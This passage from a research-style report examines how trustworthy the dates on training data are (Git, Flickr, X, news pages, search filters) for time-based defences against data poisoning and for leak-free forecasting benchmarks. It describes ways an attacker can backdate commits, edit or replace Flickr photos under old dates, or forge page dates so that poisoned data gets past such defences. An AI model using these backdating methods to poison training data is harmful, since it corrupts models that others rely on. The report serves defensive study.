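Fast retraining also shortens the time that a time-based vote's guarantee could cover. A unanimous vote of 24 models covers 12 periods, which is a year if a new model comes out every month but only 60 hours if one comes out every five hours. At five-hour intervals, covering a year would take about 3,500 models. Cursor could not hold such a vote anyway, because it keeps updating a single model. Accurate server dates would still help after someone discovered an attack, by showing which version was the last one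 saved before the attack.

### Two Git dates from the programmer's computer

A Git repository stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit records the state of the project's files, who changed them, and two dates. The author date is when someone originally made the commit, and the committer date is when someone last modified it. The dates are usually the same, but they can differ after a rebase, which rewrites existing commits, often to place them on top of newer work.

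Git normally takes both of a commit's dates from the clock of the computer that runs the command. But *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022) points out that users can set either date manually. A programmer can therefore backdate a commit without changing the computer's clock.

Even a genuine commit date may be much earlier than the day the code became public. Programmers make commits on their own machines and later push (upload) them to a shared host such as GitHub. *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009) contrasts this with older, centralised systems, where every developer could see a commit immediately. In Git, people may also reorder, edit or delete commits as they move between repositories. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) examines how long a software fix takes to reach copies of a project, many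 of them cryptocurrencies. It concludes that a copy's commit history cannot give accurate times, because projects typically import fixes by rebasing.

In a hypothetical example, a programmer wrote a piece of code in March 2026, rebased it in June and pushed it a day later. Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, then copied it.

| Date | For this code | Whose clock |
|---|---|---|
| Author date | 3 March | The programmer's computer, or whatever the programmer entered |
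| Committer date | 9 June | The programmer's computer, or whatever the programmer entered |
| Push time | 10 June | The host's server |
| Archive visit | 2 July | Software Heritage |

The birth date is 10 June, when the code became public. The author date is more than three months too early, even though nobody faked it. A chat log has no comparable gap, because the company can collect a message the moment it arrives.

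### How often Git dates are visibly wrong

Flint, Chauhan and Dyer (2021), in *Escaping the Time Pit*, searched a large collection of Java projects from GitHub for commits with suspicious dates. They found 4,735 commits dated before 19 November 1990, when the early version-control system CVS came out. Another 11 were dated later than the release of the collection, and 26,252 were dated earlier than their parent, the commit they build on.

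In the 2022 extension, Flint and colleagues removed duplicate commits, which probably explains much of the drop in the Java counts. They also added two more GitHub collections and one from SourceForge, an older host whose projects used other version-control systems.

| Collection | Commits | Too old | Out of order | In the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Java | 23,229,406 | 3,612 | 13,599 | 11 |
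| GitHub, Kotlin | 11,022,118 | 6 | 2,635 | 0 |
| GitHub, Python | 5,427,215 | 20 | 12,275 | 4 |
| SourceForge | 15,063,073 | 46,266 | 65,238 | 75 |

Fewer than one in a thousand of the Git commits failed any of the tests. Most failures look like accidents. Of the 3,612 Java commits that were too old, 3,576 had the timestamp zero, which represents the start of 1 January 1970. Across the three GitHub collections, 90% of the too-old commits whose messages the team could check showed signs of git-svn, a tool for using Git with projects kept in the older system Subversion.

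When a commit was dated earlier than its parent, the median gap was about eight hours for Java, three for Kotlin and 11 for Python, which suggests wrong time zones. Just 20 repositories accounted for 59% of these errors.

The test for future dates could miss some impossible dates. The team used the Java collection's release date, October 2019, as the cutoff, but its makers had gathered the data in 2015. The test would therefore have accepted a commit dated 2017, even though the data was gathered two years before that date.

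All three tests look for dates that are impossible or contradict each other, and a deliberate forger can avoid both. In a new repository, the attacker chooses every date and can easily produce a consistent history that appears to run from 2016 to 2019. In an existing project, the attacker can backdate a new commit only as far as the last one, because a commit dated before its parent fails the test for order. That limit is a day if the last commit was yesterday, but years if it was in 2019. So the low error rate shows that honest mistakes are rare, but it is little evidence of how many dates an attacker could falsify.

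Flint and colleagues recommend several filters, including removing all commits dated before 2014 and those with timestamps below 1, which would eliminate around 98% of the bad commits they observed. This is sensible for researchers who worry about faulty tools, but an attacker can choose a date in 2015. They also suggest ignoring the dates and using only the order of the commits, which is enough for some research, but a defence that sorts samples by month needs the dates.

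Backdating a commit that is already public is harder to hide. Git identifies each commit by a cryptographic hash that covers its dates and the hashes of its parents. Changing a date therefore changes the hash of that commit and of every commit built on it, so anyone who saved the old hashes can detect it.

### Clocks the programmer does not control

When someone edits a file on GitHub's website, GitHub's server creates the commit and sets its date. Flint and colleagues describe a case in which a commit from a programmer's computer was dated 6:39 pm and the next one, made on the website, was dated 5:56 pm. If GitHub's clock was right, the computer's clock or time zone was wrong by at least 43 minutes. They found 864 out-of-order commits that GitHub had marked as verified, and they attribute many bad dates to this kind of mismatch between a user's computer and GitHub's server.

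When someone pushes code, the host can log the arrival time by its own clock. An attacker can delay a push but can't backdate its arrival. However, the commit doesn't include the push time, so a developer who only downloads the repository gets the programmer's two dates and has to get the push time from the host.

Software Heritage's visit times offer an independent check on commit dates. One of the Java projects had eight commits dated 2 January 1970, probably because something went wrong when its owner moved it from another host. Flint and colleagues link to the archive's copy of that project from 29 July 2015. Like a web crawl, the visit gives only the latest date the code could have been written, and the code may be much older if the archive rarely visits the repository. A push log would give a closer limit, but using it requires trusting the host.

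An archive also keeps evidence that the host may lose. By October 2021, 917 of the 7,569 projects with suspicious dates had disappeared from GitHub, but Software Heritage had copies of all of them. The team excluded 1,154 of the 38,624 suspicious Git commits because it could not find them on GitHub or in Software Heritage, possibly because the archive had copied some projects at a different time from the research collection.

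The research collection Boa keeps a date for every commit, and Flint and colleagues compared those dates with the release date of the whole collection. Anyone who trained a model on Boa's data and used the commit dates as creation dates would be relying on dates from each programmer's computer. They also looked for the same projects in 11 other published datasets built from Git repositories. Flint and colleagues found bad dates in nine of those datasets, which other papers had cited 164 times in total.

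The gap between commit and push also matters for evaluations. *SWE-Time* (2026) tests how well AI agents understand a software project at a given point in its past, using 1,661 cases from 65 GitHub repositories. In one of its two tasks, the agent sees the repository's history up to a cutoff taken from a bug report. In the other, it sees the files as they were before a change, without any Git history. If such a benchmark selected commits by date alone, it could include a fix written before the cutoff but pushed afterwards. *SWE-Time* uses automated checks to exclude later evidence, and a person reviews every case for leaked answers.

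### What developers have to disclose about dates

The public cannot see a company's chat logs or its records of when it collected code. Two sets of rules now require developers to publish some information about the dates of their training data, but only for whole datasets or models.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. Two of the summary's 12 items concern dates. Developers must give the period in which they collected the data, noting if collection is continuing, and the dates they first used the datasets in development. California re-enacted the section in 2025, and the text in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* has the same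 two items.

OpenAI states in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it started collecting data in approximately 2018, continues to do so, and first used its datasets in 2021. These dates apply to all its systems together. Anthropic's filing follows the law's list item by item, but neither company identifies specific datasets, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

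Developers must also publish documentation before each substantial modification, which by law includes retraining that materially changes a system's performance. It is unclear how this applies to a model that changes every five hours. A notice that collection is continuing would presumably stay accurate from one version to the next because it contains so little information.

The European Union requires a separate summary for each general-purpose model, on a standard template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has a field for the latest date of data collection, where OpenAI states that it collected some data "no later than 6 August 2026", four weeks before it released the model in the EU. For data from web crawlers, it gives a collection period of approximately March 2013 to May 2026. The section on user data has no date field. OpenAI states there that it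 may use interactions from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, but does not say what period they come from.

The crawl period includes 2013, but OpenAI's own crawler cannot have captured anything then because the company was founded in December 2015. In California, OpenAI says its data collection began in about 2018. The earliest dates may be capture dates from someone else's crawl or publication dates on the pages, but OpenAI doesn't explain which.

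If researchers discovered that someone had begun planting poisoned pages on the web in June 2026, it would matter whether May 2026 is the last capture date or the last publication date. If it is the last capture date, the crawled part of GPT-6 Astra's training data cannot contain those pages. If it is the last publication date, the crawled part could include a page planted in June with a false April date. In either case, poisoned data could have come from another source, because the summary gives no separate end dates for licensed data, public datasets or conversations with users.

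## Flickr photographs: upload dates taken from a third-party platform

A company that trains on photographs from someone else's website usually relies on the dates the website supplies, because it has no server log of its own. Flickr, a photo-sharing site that opened in 2004, is a good test case for such dates because researchers have built several dated benchmarks from its photographs.

Most of them start from YFCC100M, a dataset of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that users uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under licences that allow reuse. The basic release contains a record for each item, with its identifier, user, camera, licence, links and two dates, but not the images or videos themselves (Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues, 2015, *YFCC100M*).

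### The date taken and the date uploaded

The date taken normally comes from the camera, and the upload date comes from Flickr. *Flourishes, Craftsmanship, Dates, History, and Flickr* (2011), a blog post by someone who worked at Flickr, explains how the site stores them. The upload date is stored as a count of seconds, so it refers to the same moment in every time zone. The date taken is a calendar date and clock time that the user can edit, and Flickr accepts dates centuries before the invention of photography. Users can also mark the date taken as accurate only to the month or year, or as "circa", which means within five years.

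Users can have honest reasons for setting an old date taken. Thomee and colleagues found scans of books and newspapers dated to the early 19th century, when the originals were published. But even a correct date taken is a poor birth date, because nobody could have collected an 1890 photograph from Flickr before someone uploaded it.

The date taken is also often wrong. Thomee and colleagues note that people don't always set their camera clocks, and that some items appear to come from the distant past or the future. About 400,000 items, or 0.4% of the dataset, have dates outside 2000 to 2014. Some of these are old pictures with correct dates, so fewer than 0.4% have a visibly impossible date. The share of wrong dates could be much higher, since a clock that is a year slow usually gives a date within that period.

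Smaller errors are common. *Who's Time Is It Anyway?* compared camera times with GPS times in a sample of 10 million public Flickr photos and found that 37% differed by more than an hour. Many of these errors probably come from travellers who forget to change the time zone on their cameras. Errors this small hardly matter to a defence that sorts samples by month.

Missing dates are harder to count because Flickr seems to fill them in. *What happens when you replace a photo on Flickr?*, a developer's test of the site, shows the record for one picture whose date taken is marked as unknown but still given as 06:26:16 on 7 February 2024. The picture was uploaded at 14:26:25 UTC, or 06:26:25 on the US Pacific coast, so Flickr apparently used the upload time. A dataset that copied the date without the "unknown" mark would contain an ordinary-looking date that no camera had recorded.

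### Users can change the upload date

Users can edit the upload date too, although it looks like an entry in a server log. The documentation for Flickrex, a library for programs that communicate with Flickr, lists a function to "set one or both of the dates" of a photo. SourceForge's *set post date to creation date* (2008), a feature request for a photo tool, says that one of these is the upload date and that Flickr rejects upload dates earlier than the day the user's account was created. *Flourishes, Craftsmanship, Dates, History, and Flickr* gives the same limit.

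People have a harmless reason to change upload dates. According to Flickr's help pages, visitors who are not logged in see a user's photos in order of upload, and the user cannot choose a different order for them. Someone who wants these visitors to see old holiday pictures in the order they were taken therefore has to change the upload dates. The *flickr photostream sorter*, a free command-line tool on PyPI, does this automatically by setting each photo's upload date to its date taken. It is unclear how many users have changed their upload dates, by hand or with a tool.

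An edited upload date can then enter other datasets under a different name. The Openverse media catalogue imports pictures from Flickr and stores their upload date as the publication date, according to WordPress' *Provider API* documentation. Anyone who builds a dataset from the catalogue may not realise that Flickr users can change this date.

Flickr rejects upload dates earlier than the day an account was opened, which still helps against poisoning. If an attacker opens new accounts for the attack and counts as active from that day, Wang and Feizi's assumption about birth dates holds. But an attacker could still backdate photos using old accounts, which they might buy, steal or have opened years ago.

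The age of the attacker's oldest account therefore limits the damage. Suppose an operator sorts photos by upload date and uses the vote of 24 monthly models, as in the HuffPost example. The attacker uploads everything in one afternoon in October 2026.

| Oldest account opened | Monthly models the attacker can reach | Could a unanimous vote change? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | 1 | No |
| April 2026 | 7 | No |
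| November 2025 | 12 | No, ignoring ties |
| October 2025 | 13 | Yes |
| 2012 | 24 | Yes |

These figures follow from the method and assume that the operator has no saved models and trains all 24 from a fresh download after the attack.

Photo identifiers may reveal changed upload dates. The Flickr picture in the 2011 blog post has an identifier of about 4.7 billion, while the one from February 2024 has an identifier of about 53.5 billion. If Flickr assigns identifiers in roughly increasing order, as these two suggest, a photo with an identifier near 53.5 billion and an upload date in 2012 must have been backdated. Since YFCC100M includes both the identifier and the upload date, researchers could look for such mismatches across all 100 million items to estimate how often users change upload dates by large amounts.

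### A new picture under an old date

The check would not detect someone who replaces the picture itself. Flickr lets users replace a photo after uploading it. *What happens when you replace a photo on Flickr?* reports that a replaced photo kept its identifier and upload date, and that the date still didn't change when the developer replaced the photo again several months later.

The replacement did change the record's last-update time and its "secret", a short code that Flickr stores with each photo. But any edit, even a new title, changes the update time. The developer found no sign of the replacement on the website and did not know of a reliable way to detect it through Flickr's programming interface. A collector could tell that the secret had changed only if they had saved the old one.

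The owner of a genuine 2012 Flickr photo can replace it with a new picture in 2026 and keep the original date without editing it. Each new picture needs an old photo to replace, so an account with three photos from 2012 can hold only three new pictures under those dates. Backdating works for as many pictures as the attacker can upload.

Datasets that store direct links may get some accidental protection. Flickr's image addresses contain the secret, so a link saved before the replacement probably stops working instead of leading to the new picture. Saved copies protect better because the owner cannot alter them, and Thomee and colleagues planned to store copies of the photos and videos to keep the dataset intact.

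### Which dates the benchmarks use

Most image benchmarks with dates come from research on continual learning. In *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) wanted to test continual learning on things whose appearance had really changed, such as computers, cameras and cosplay costumes. They sorted 7.85 million images from YFCC100M by upload date to recreate the order in which they arrived on Flickr. Sorting by the date taken would have put a scan of an 1890 photograph before everything else.

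They then divided the images into 11 groups of 713,626. They used the earliest group only for pretraining and took labelled examples from the other ten. The earliest group runs from 1 January 2004 to April 2007, when Flickr had fewer users, and the others each cover seven to 11 months. The stated start date is several weeks before Flickr opened to the public. It may only be a rounded date, but if it belongs to a real photo, the upload date is wrong.

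Later users of the benchmark can overlook such details. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) tests its methods on a version of CLEAR with 100 kinds of object and describes its ten tasks as "one per year". In Lin and colleagues' original version, the ten labelled groups cover only seven years, from April 2007 to April 2014.

Lin and colleagues also kept an image only if its upload date was strictly later than its date taken. This check removes photos from cameras whose clocks ran far ahead, and it may also remove photos whose owners had set the upload date to match the date taken. But it doesn't stop an attacker, who can edit both dates and set the upload date a day after the date taken.

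The rule can also reject good photos. Suppose someone in Tokyo takes a picture at 15:00 and uploads it at 16:00. Flickr stores the upload time in UTC, as 07:00, but stores the date taken as 15:00 with no time zone. If a script compares the two without converting them, the photo appears to have been uploaded eight hours before it was taken. California is behind UTC, so the same mistake makes uploads there look later than they were, and a photo whose date taken is later than its upload can pass.

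*TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) studies how to update CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. This required much more data, and the team built three dated training sets from different sources.

| Training set | Source | Date used | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-YFCC | 15 million Flickr photos | Upload date | Flickr, but the user can change it |
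| TiC-RedCaps | 12 million Reddit posts | Creation time of the post | Reddit |
| TiC-DataComp | 12.7 billion pictures with captions from Common Crawl | Month of the earliest crawl that contains the pair | Common Crawl |

The choice of dates depended largely on what was available. YFCC100M and RedCaps already came with times, but the DataComp collection had none, so Garg and colleagues matched it to Common Crawl's files and kept the date when each link and its caption first appeared together. The link and caption were on the web by that date, but the picture at that address may have changed later, as it can for any image list that stores only links.

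The TiC-DataComp experiments grouped the data by year, but merged the early years because they had less data, and labelled the merged batch with its latest year. This first batch is dated 2016 but includes pairs from 2014 and 2015, so some pairs are dated up to two years late. A poisoning defence can tolerate this error.

The TiC-CLIP paper tests how well crawl dates match upload dates. It takes 10,000 Flickr pictures from TiC-DataComp, gets each one's upload time from Flickr and treats it as correct. The two dates were clearly correlated, and the paper concludes that the crawl date is, on average, a reasonable substitute for the upload date.

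This is good evidence about ordinary delays between upload and crawl, assuming that few users edit their upload dates. It is weak evidence about deliberate backdating, because it treats the upload date as the true date, and an attacker can change that date. When the upload and crawl dates conflict, the crawl date is often the better evidence. If a crawl from 2015 contains a Flickr picture with an upload date in 2018, the user probably changed the date. An upload date in 2012 with a first crawl in 2018 doesn't show whether the user changed the date, because crawlers may not have reached the picture earlier, as with the old blog post.

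A few false dates probably make little difference to research on how models age. Garg and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, were about 8% less accurate than newer models at matching pictures and captions from 2021 and 2022. That result is an average over thousands of pairs, but a poisoning guarantee has to hold in the worst case, so the same rate of false dates could matter far more.

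### Identifiers that contain the time

X, formerly Twitter, includes the time of a post in its identifier. Since November 2010 it has used a system called Snowflake, which creates a 64-bit number for each post. One bit is unused, 41 bits hold the time in milliseconds, 10 identify the machine that created the number, and 12 hold a counter that distinguishes posts from the same machine in the same millisecond.

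The machine and the counter take up the last 22 bits, so dividing by 2²² and dropping the remainder leaves only the time. Snowflake counts from a moment on 4 November 2010, which is 1,288,834,974,657 milliseconds after the start of 1970. The time of a post, in milliseconds since 1970, is therefore:

time = ⌊identifier / 2²²⌋ + 1,288,834,974,657

For the identifier 1541815603606036480, the calculation is:

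1. 1541815603606036480 / 4,194,304, rounded down, is 367,597,485,448.
2. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives 1,656,432,460,105.
3. That is 28 June 2022 at 16:07:40.105 UTC.

A user cannot choose the time in a post's identifier, because X's servers create the identifier when the post arrives. Someone who takes over an account from 2009 still cannot use it to publish a new post under an old date. Editing an old post doesn't give the new text the old date either, because X gives each edited version its own identifier. A web page that the post links to may change later, but the date remains accurate for the post's own text.

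A dataset that lists X posts by identifier therefore contains their dates even if it has no date column. But an identifier doesn't prove that a post is genuine, because anyone can run the calculation backwards to produce a number for any moment in 2015 and attach it to invented text. Collectors who get posts directly from X don't have this problem. Someone who downloads a dataset from a stranger has to look up each post to check it, and can't do so if the post has since been deleted.

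Other services give owners more control over dates than Flickr does. Facebook has let page owners backdate their posts, and a self-run blog can display any publication date. Services differ in how far back owners can date a new item and in whether they can replace an old item's content while keeping its date.

| Date | Earliest date for a new item | Can new content take over an old date? |
|---|---|---|
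| Time in an X identifier | The moment of posting | No, an edit creates a new identifier |
| Flickr upload date | The day the account opened | Yes, by replacing the photo |
| Flickr date taken | Centuries ago | Yes, by replacing the photo |
| Publication date on a self-run blog | Any date | Yes, by editing the post |

An attacker who steals a Flickr account created in 2012 can give new photos any upload date since then and can also replace the pictures already there. An X account of the same age is much less useful to an attacker. It may bring followers and a reputation, but every new post carries the current time.

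## News articles: publication dates read from the page

Flickr supplies a photo's dates in fixed fields. A news site usually just serves a web page, and the collector has to find the date in it. A single page can contain many dates, such as those of its last update, the events it describes and the other articles it links to. Extraction software therefore looks in several places, roughly in order of reliability:

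1. Many publishers include a block of structured data in a format called JSON-LD, which describes the article to search engines and has a field for the publication date.
2. The page's HTML header may contain a metadata tag with the publication time, which browsers don't display.
3. HTML has a special tag for times in the visible text. The software prefers one labelled as the publication time, and otherwise takes the first on the page.
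4. The visible text may include a phrase such as "Published 6 August 2026", and the address may include /2026/08/06/.
5. If all else fails, the software guesses from whatever dates it can find.

The methods near the end of the list can easily go wrong. The first time shown on a page may belong to a different article in a sidebar, and 6/8/2026 means August in Britain but June in the United States. All five methods also have the weakness that the publisher controls everything the software reads.

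### 281,620 articles from the archives

GDELT, a project that monitors news around the world, has a gap in its records from 14 June to 2 July 2025 because its data collection failed. *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) filled part of the gap with 281,620 articles from archived web pages. The Wayback Machine, a public web archive, supplied 256,617 of them, and Common Crawl supplied the rest. An article qualified only if the publication date on its page fell within the gap.

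| Where the software found the date | Share of articles | Of these, dated to the minute |
|---|---|---|
| JSON-LD | 62.2% | 98.8% |
| HTML metadata | 20.2% | 97.2% |
| Time tag labelled as publication | 1.8% | 89.9% |
| First time tag on the page | 1.8% | 96.4% |
| The extractor's fallback methods | 14.1% | 0% |

84.3% of the articles have a publication time to the minute, and 15.7% have only a day. The dataset stores most day-only dates as midnight, which creates a false peak of 38,568 articles in the first 15 minutes after midnight UTC. This would mislead anyone studying what time newspapers publish, but it hardly affects a defence that sorts samples by month.

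The 84.3% measures how precise the dates are, not how many are right. Klimin did not check a random sample by hand and recommends doing so before treating the times as verified. Comparing them with the dates in the articles' URLs would not confirm that they are right, since the extractor may have taken its dates from the URLs.

The way the dataset was built also hides large errors. If the software misread an article's year, the article fell outside the gap and never entered the dataset. An article from another year could have entered if its page carried a false June 2025 date.

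### What 8,062 impossible dates can show

The dataset also records when the archive captured each page. For 8,062 articles, or 2.9%, the archive captured the page before its stated publication time. When a page gives a day but no time, Klimin counts a conflict only if the capture came before that day began.

Each of these records must contain a mistake, because an archive cannot fetch an article that is not yet online. Klimin suggests errors in date extraction, changes to the page and errors in the record of where the copy came from, but does not say how common each is. Time zones could explain many of the cases. When a Sydney newspaper publishes at 09:00 in June, it is 23:00 UTC on the previous day. If the software reads 09:00 as UTC, the stated time is ten hours late. Among articles dated to the minute, the median delay between publication and capture was 5.7 hours for the Wayback Machine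 and 1.2 hours for Common Crawl, so a ten-hour error would often make the capture appear earlier than publication.

This check finds only dates that are too late, so it can't detect backdating, which makes a date too early. An article written in September 2026 but dated June 2025 would look like a June 2025 article that the archive first saved 15 months later. The 2.9% is therefore neither an estimate of backdating nor an upper limit on it. It also isn't the overall error rate, because a date that is three hours late passes the check if the archive saved the page six hours after publication.

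A long delay between the stated date and the first sighting is a more useful warning sign of backdating. GDELT labels each record with the 15-minute update in which it appeared, and this label serves as a first-seen date. Klimin compared these labels with the stated publication times of 1.46 million articles from the weeks around the gap. The median delay was 129 minutes. For 3.8% of the articles, the stated time was later than GDELT's own update, which is also impossible. For 1.7% (24,848 articles), the stated date was more than 30 days before the update. Many of these are presumably old articles that GDELT found late. Backdated articles would look the same, unless another archive had earlier copies of the genuinely old ones.

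### A date without a time

Small errors matter more when money depends on who published first. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) studies ways for AI companies to pay publishers for the facts in AI-generated answers. One of the paper's rules gives the whole payment for a fact to the first publisher to report it. The paper tests this rule on answers to 1,974 search queries about the war between the United States and Iran.

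Of the 7,553 web addresses behind these answers, 87.2% had a publication time. But for 3,043 addresses the time was exactly midnight, which suggests that the crawler had found only a date. That leaves 47% with a more exact time, far below the 84.3% in Klimin's dataset. The share was lower for established news organisations (33.3%) than for other sites (58.4%).

One specialised information site ranked 95th, with 0.19% of the money, when all publishers of a fact shared the payment equally. Under the first-publisher rule it ranked fourth, with 3.70%, ahead of almost every newsroom. Mobius and colleagues think it rose because its timestamps sort early, not because it broke the news. For example, an article whose date is stored as midnight sorts ahead of articles from the same day that carry real times.

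They also tried treating dates without a time as noon, counting all articles from the same day as ties, and using only exact times. The established publishers' combined share stayed between 46.3% and 49.6% in every case, so the unreliable times had little effect on the total, though they can greatly change what one site earns. They found no deliberate backdating, but a rule like this would give every publisher a financial reason to try it.

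### An audit of search-engine date filters

Search engines also assign dates to pages, and users can restrict a search to pages from before a certain day. Researchers use this filter to test how well AI models forecast. They choose a question whose outcome is already known and let the model read only what was online when the question was first asked. If a later page gets through, the model can look up the answer.

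*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo. The team took 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the team collected about 100 pages per search engine, with the filter set to the day the question opened. DuckDuckGo returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

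Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then read each page alongside the question and its answer. It scored any later information from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer), with 3 meaning a major clue. Two people also scored 134 of the pages, and the model's scores matched theirs 76.1% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as equal. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
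|---|---|---|
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least a weak clue on some page | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Questions with at least a major clue on some page | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with the answer on some page | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Leaks were more common with older cutoffs. About 46% of Google's pages contained information from after a 2021 cutoff, but only 27% contained information from after a 2025 cutoff, probably because publishers had had less time to change them.

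To see how much the leaks help a forecaster, El Lahib and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

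The experiment used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the forecasting model's training data ended, and only pages from Google.

| Pages the model could read | Average number per question | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| Pages without later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages with a major clue or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages with the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model did far better with about five leaky pages than with more than 70 clean ones, which left it barely better than a coin toss. Pages with major clues helped even when the answer was available, apparently because they kept the model from relying on a single passage it had misread.

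These numbers overstate the error in a typical evaluation, because the team chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and showed the model only the leaky pages. The same model scored the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have misread some pages the same way both times.

### How later text gets past the filter

El Lahib and colleagues identify four causes. The simplest is that publishers update their pages. For a question from November 2021 about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a database of missile launches. The database first appeared in 2017, but its owner kept adding launches until 2023.

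The search returned a 2016 article for the same question. The article itself contained nothing new, but a list of related articles on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Dates on the page can also be wrong. In a search about new NATO members with a cutoff in November 2021, one page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but included the fact that Finland had joined in 2023. Reading the date from the page as a second check would not have caught this error.

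The remaining cause is missing information. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs from 1951 to 2025 and lists no war. A model asked to forecast as of October 2021 whether there will be a war by 2024 can infer from the timeline that there wasn't one. This is a problem for evaluations but of little use for poisoning, unlike the other three causes, which put new text under an old date.

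Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, describe a larger error. Google gave one search result a publication date of 17 April 2019, but the page contained US cinema takings for 13–15 March 2026. They suspect the wrong date came from an outdated or forged field in the site's publishing software. They also argue that no single date can describe some pages. For example, a Yahoo Finance page with a company's past share prices keeps the same address for years, but its table always runs up to the latest trading day.

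### What forecasting benchmarks do instead

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much of a model's reasoning depends on such leaks. They split the model's explanation for each forecast into claims, estimated how much each claim had influenced the forecast, and checked whether that claim was public before the cutoff. All 827 questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so real leaks could come only from the search results. With date-filtered search, information from after the cutoff accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the reasoning, weighted by influence, compared with at most 0.6% without search. Checking every claim and basing the final forecast only on those that passed reduced the share with search to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

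Other systems have a language model check each search result before the forecaster sees it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) combines this check with a search-engine date filter and blocks web addresses where the answer is likely to appear. Chai and colleagues check both the short extracts in search results and the full pages. The main drawback of these checks is that they also remove legitimate material.

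| What the filter checked | Leaks it missed | Clean items it removed |
|---|---|---|
| Search results, Murphy | 21 of 341 | 577 of 1,931 (29.9%) |
| Search extracts, Chai and colleagues | 2 of 26 | 4 of 124 (3.2%) |
| Full pages, Chai and colleagues | 0 of 41 | 14 of 109 (12.8%) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because Murphy used a second language model to identify leaks, while Chai and colleagues labelled a sample without knowing the filter's results. Even so, almost two-thirds of what Murphy's filter removed contained no leak. Murphy expects that a more powerful model would make fewer mistakes, but chose not to pay for one. Chai and colleagues accept such losses because a single leak can reveal the answer, while a forecaster can often find the lost background on another page.

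Chai and colleagues' filter also has access to the correct answer, which can bias what it removes. It blocked a *Variety* article because the article had correctly predicted the Oscar nominations, even though it was published two days before the announcement and a forecaster could have read it then.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid this problem by hiding both the question and the answer from the model that checks the pages. The model looks only for signs that the text is too new, and rejects the whole page if it finds any or cannot tell. In runs that used web search alone, it rejected 16.0% of 302,561 pages for containing later information. A more careful second check of 3,087 pages found 14 leaks that the first check missed. All the checking cost about $1,200.

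Wang and colleagues also built an archive of 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl had captured before the cutoff of 1 July 2026. These pages need no checking, because they were already public when the crawler fetched them. In the standard setup, half the places in each set of search results are for archive pages and half are for pages from the live web. In a sample of 700 forecasts, the archive filled 91% of its places and the web filled 66%. The web shortfall is larger than the rejection rate, presumably in part because some pages failed to load.

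The archive alone gave the agents about four-fifths of the accuracy gain they got from both sources together. Clean pages had made almost no difference in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment, so the newer agents seem to make better use of them. But the archive was noticeably weaker on technology, health and culture, where the decisive information is often on company or regulator websites that a news crawl doesn't cover.

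Checking the text for mentions of later events is much less useful against poisoning, because poisoned text doesn't have to mention any. But poisoned text could not get into an archive that stopped collecting before the attacker wrote it.

### What owners and contributors can change

The owner of a news site can write any date into a page's structured data, metadata, visible text and URL. Software that compares these dates will catch a careless publisher, but an owner who wants to deceive it can make them all match. The owner can also rewrite an old article without changing its date.

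Someone who sends an article to an honest publisher can't fake its publication date, because the publisher's system sets it. The contributor can only choose when to submit the article. Wang and Feizi assumed this about HuffPost's headlines.

Besides posting comments, outsiders can get new text onto a page with an old date by asking the publisher to add a correction or a company's statement. A business that supplies the "related articles" box for other sites can change the text on thousands of old pages at once.

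An independent capture limits both groups, because neither can add a page to a crawl that has already finished. If an archive copied the article in 2019, the collector can train on that copy and ignore later changes. If the earliest copy is from 2026, the collector can use 2026 as the birth date, whatever date the page displays.

Using capture dates for everything would make some honestly dated articles look too new, but for news the difference may be small. In Klimin's dataset, archives had captured at least 95% of the articles within six days of their stated dates. A collector could therefore accept a stated date if an archive captured the same text no more than seven days later, and use the capture date otherwise. Nobody could then backdate an article by more than a week, so a monthly vote would lose at most one month of protection. This rule is an inference from Klimin's figures, which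 cover only archived articles, and it would need testing on other collections.

However, archives have large gaps. Klimin looked for articles from 5,548 news sources and found no archived addresses for 529 of them and no retrievable text for another 713. Correctly dated articles from those sources would have no early capture to support their dates. A replayed page can also combine HTML from one date with data from another, so text that loads separately, as in many "related articles" boxes, may be newer than the capture date suggests.

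## Wikipedia dumps: exact edit times and a predictable copying schedule

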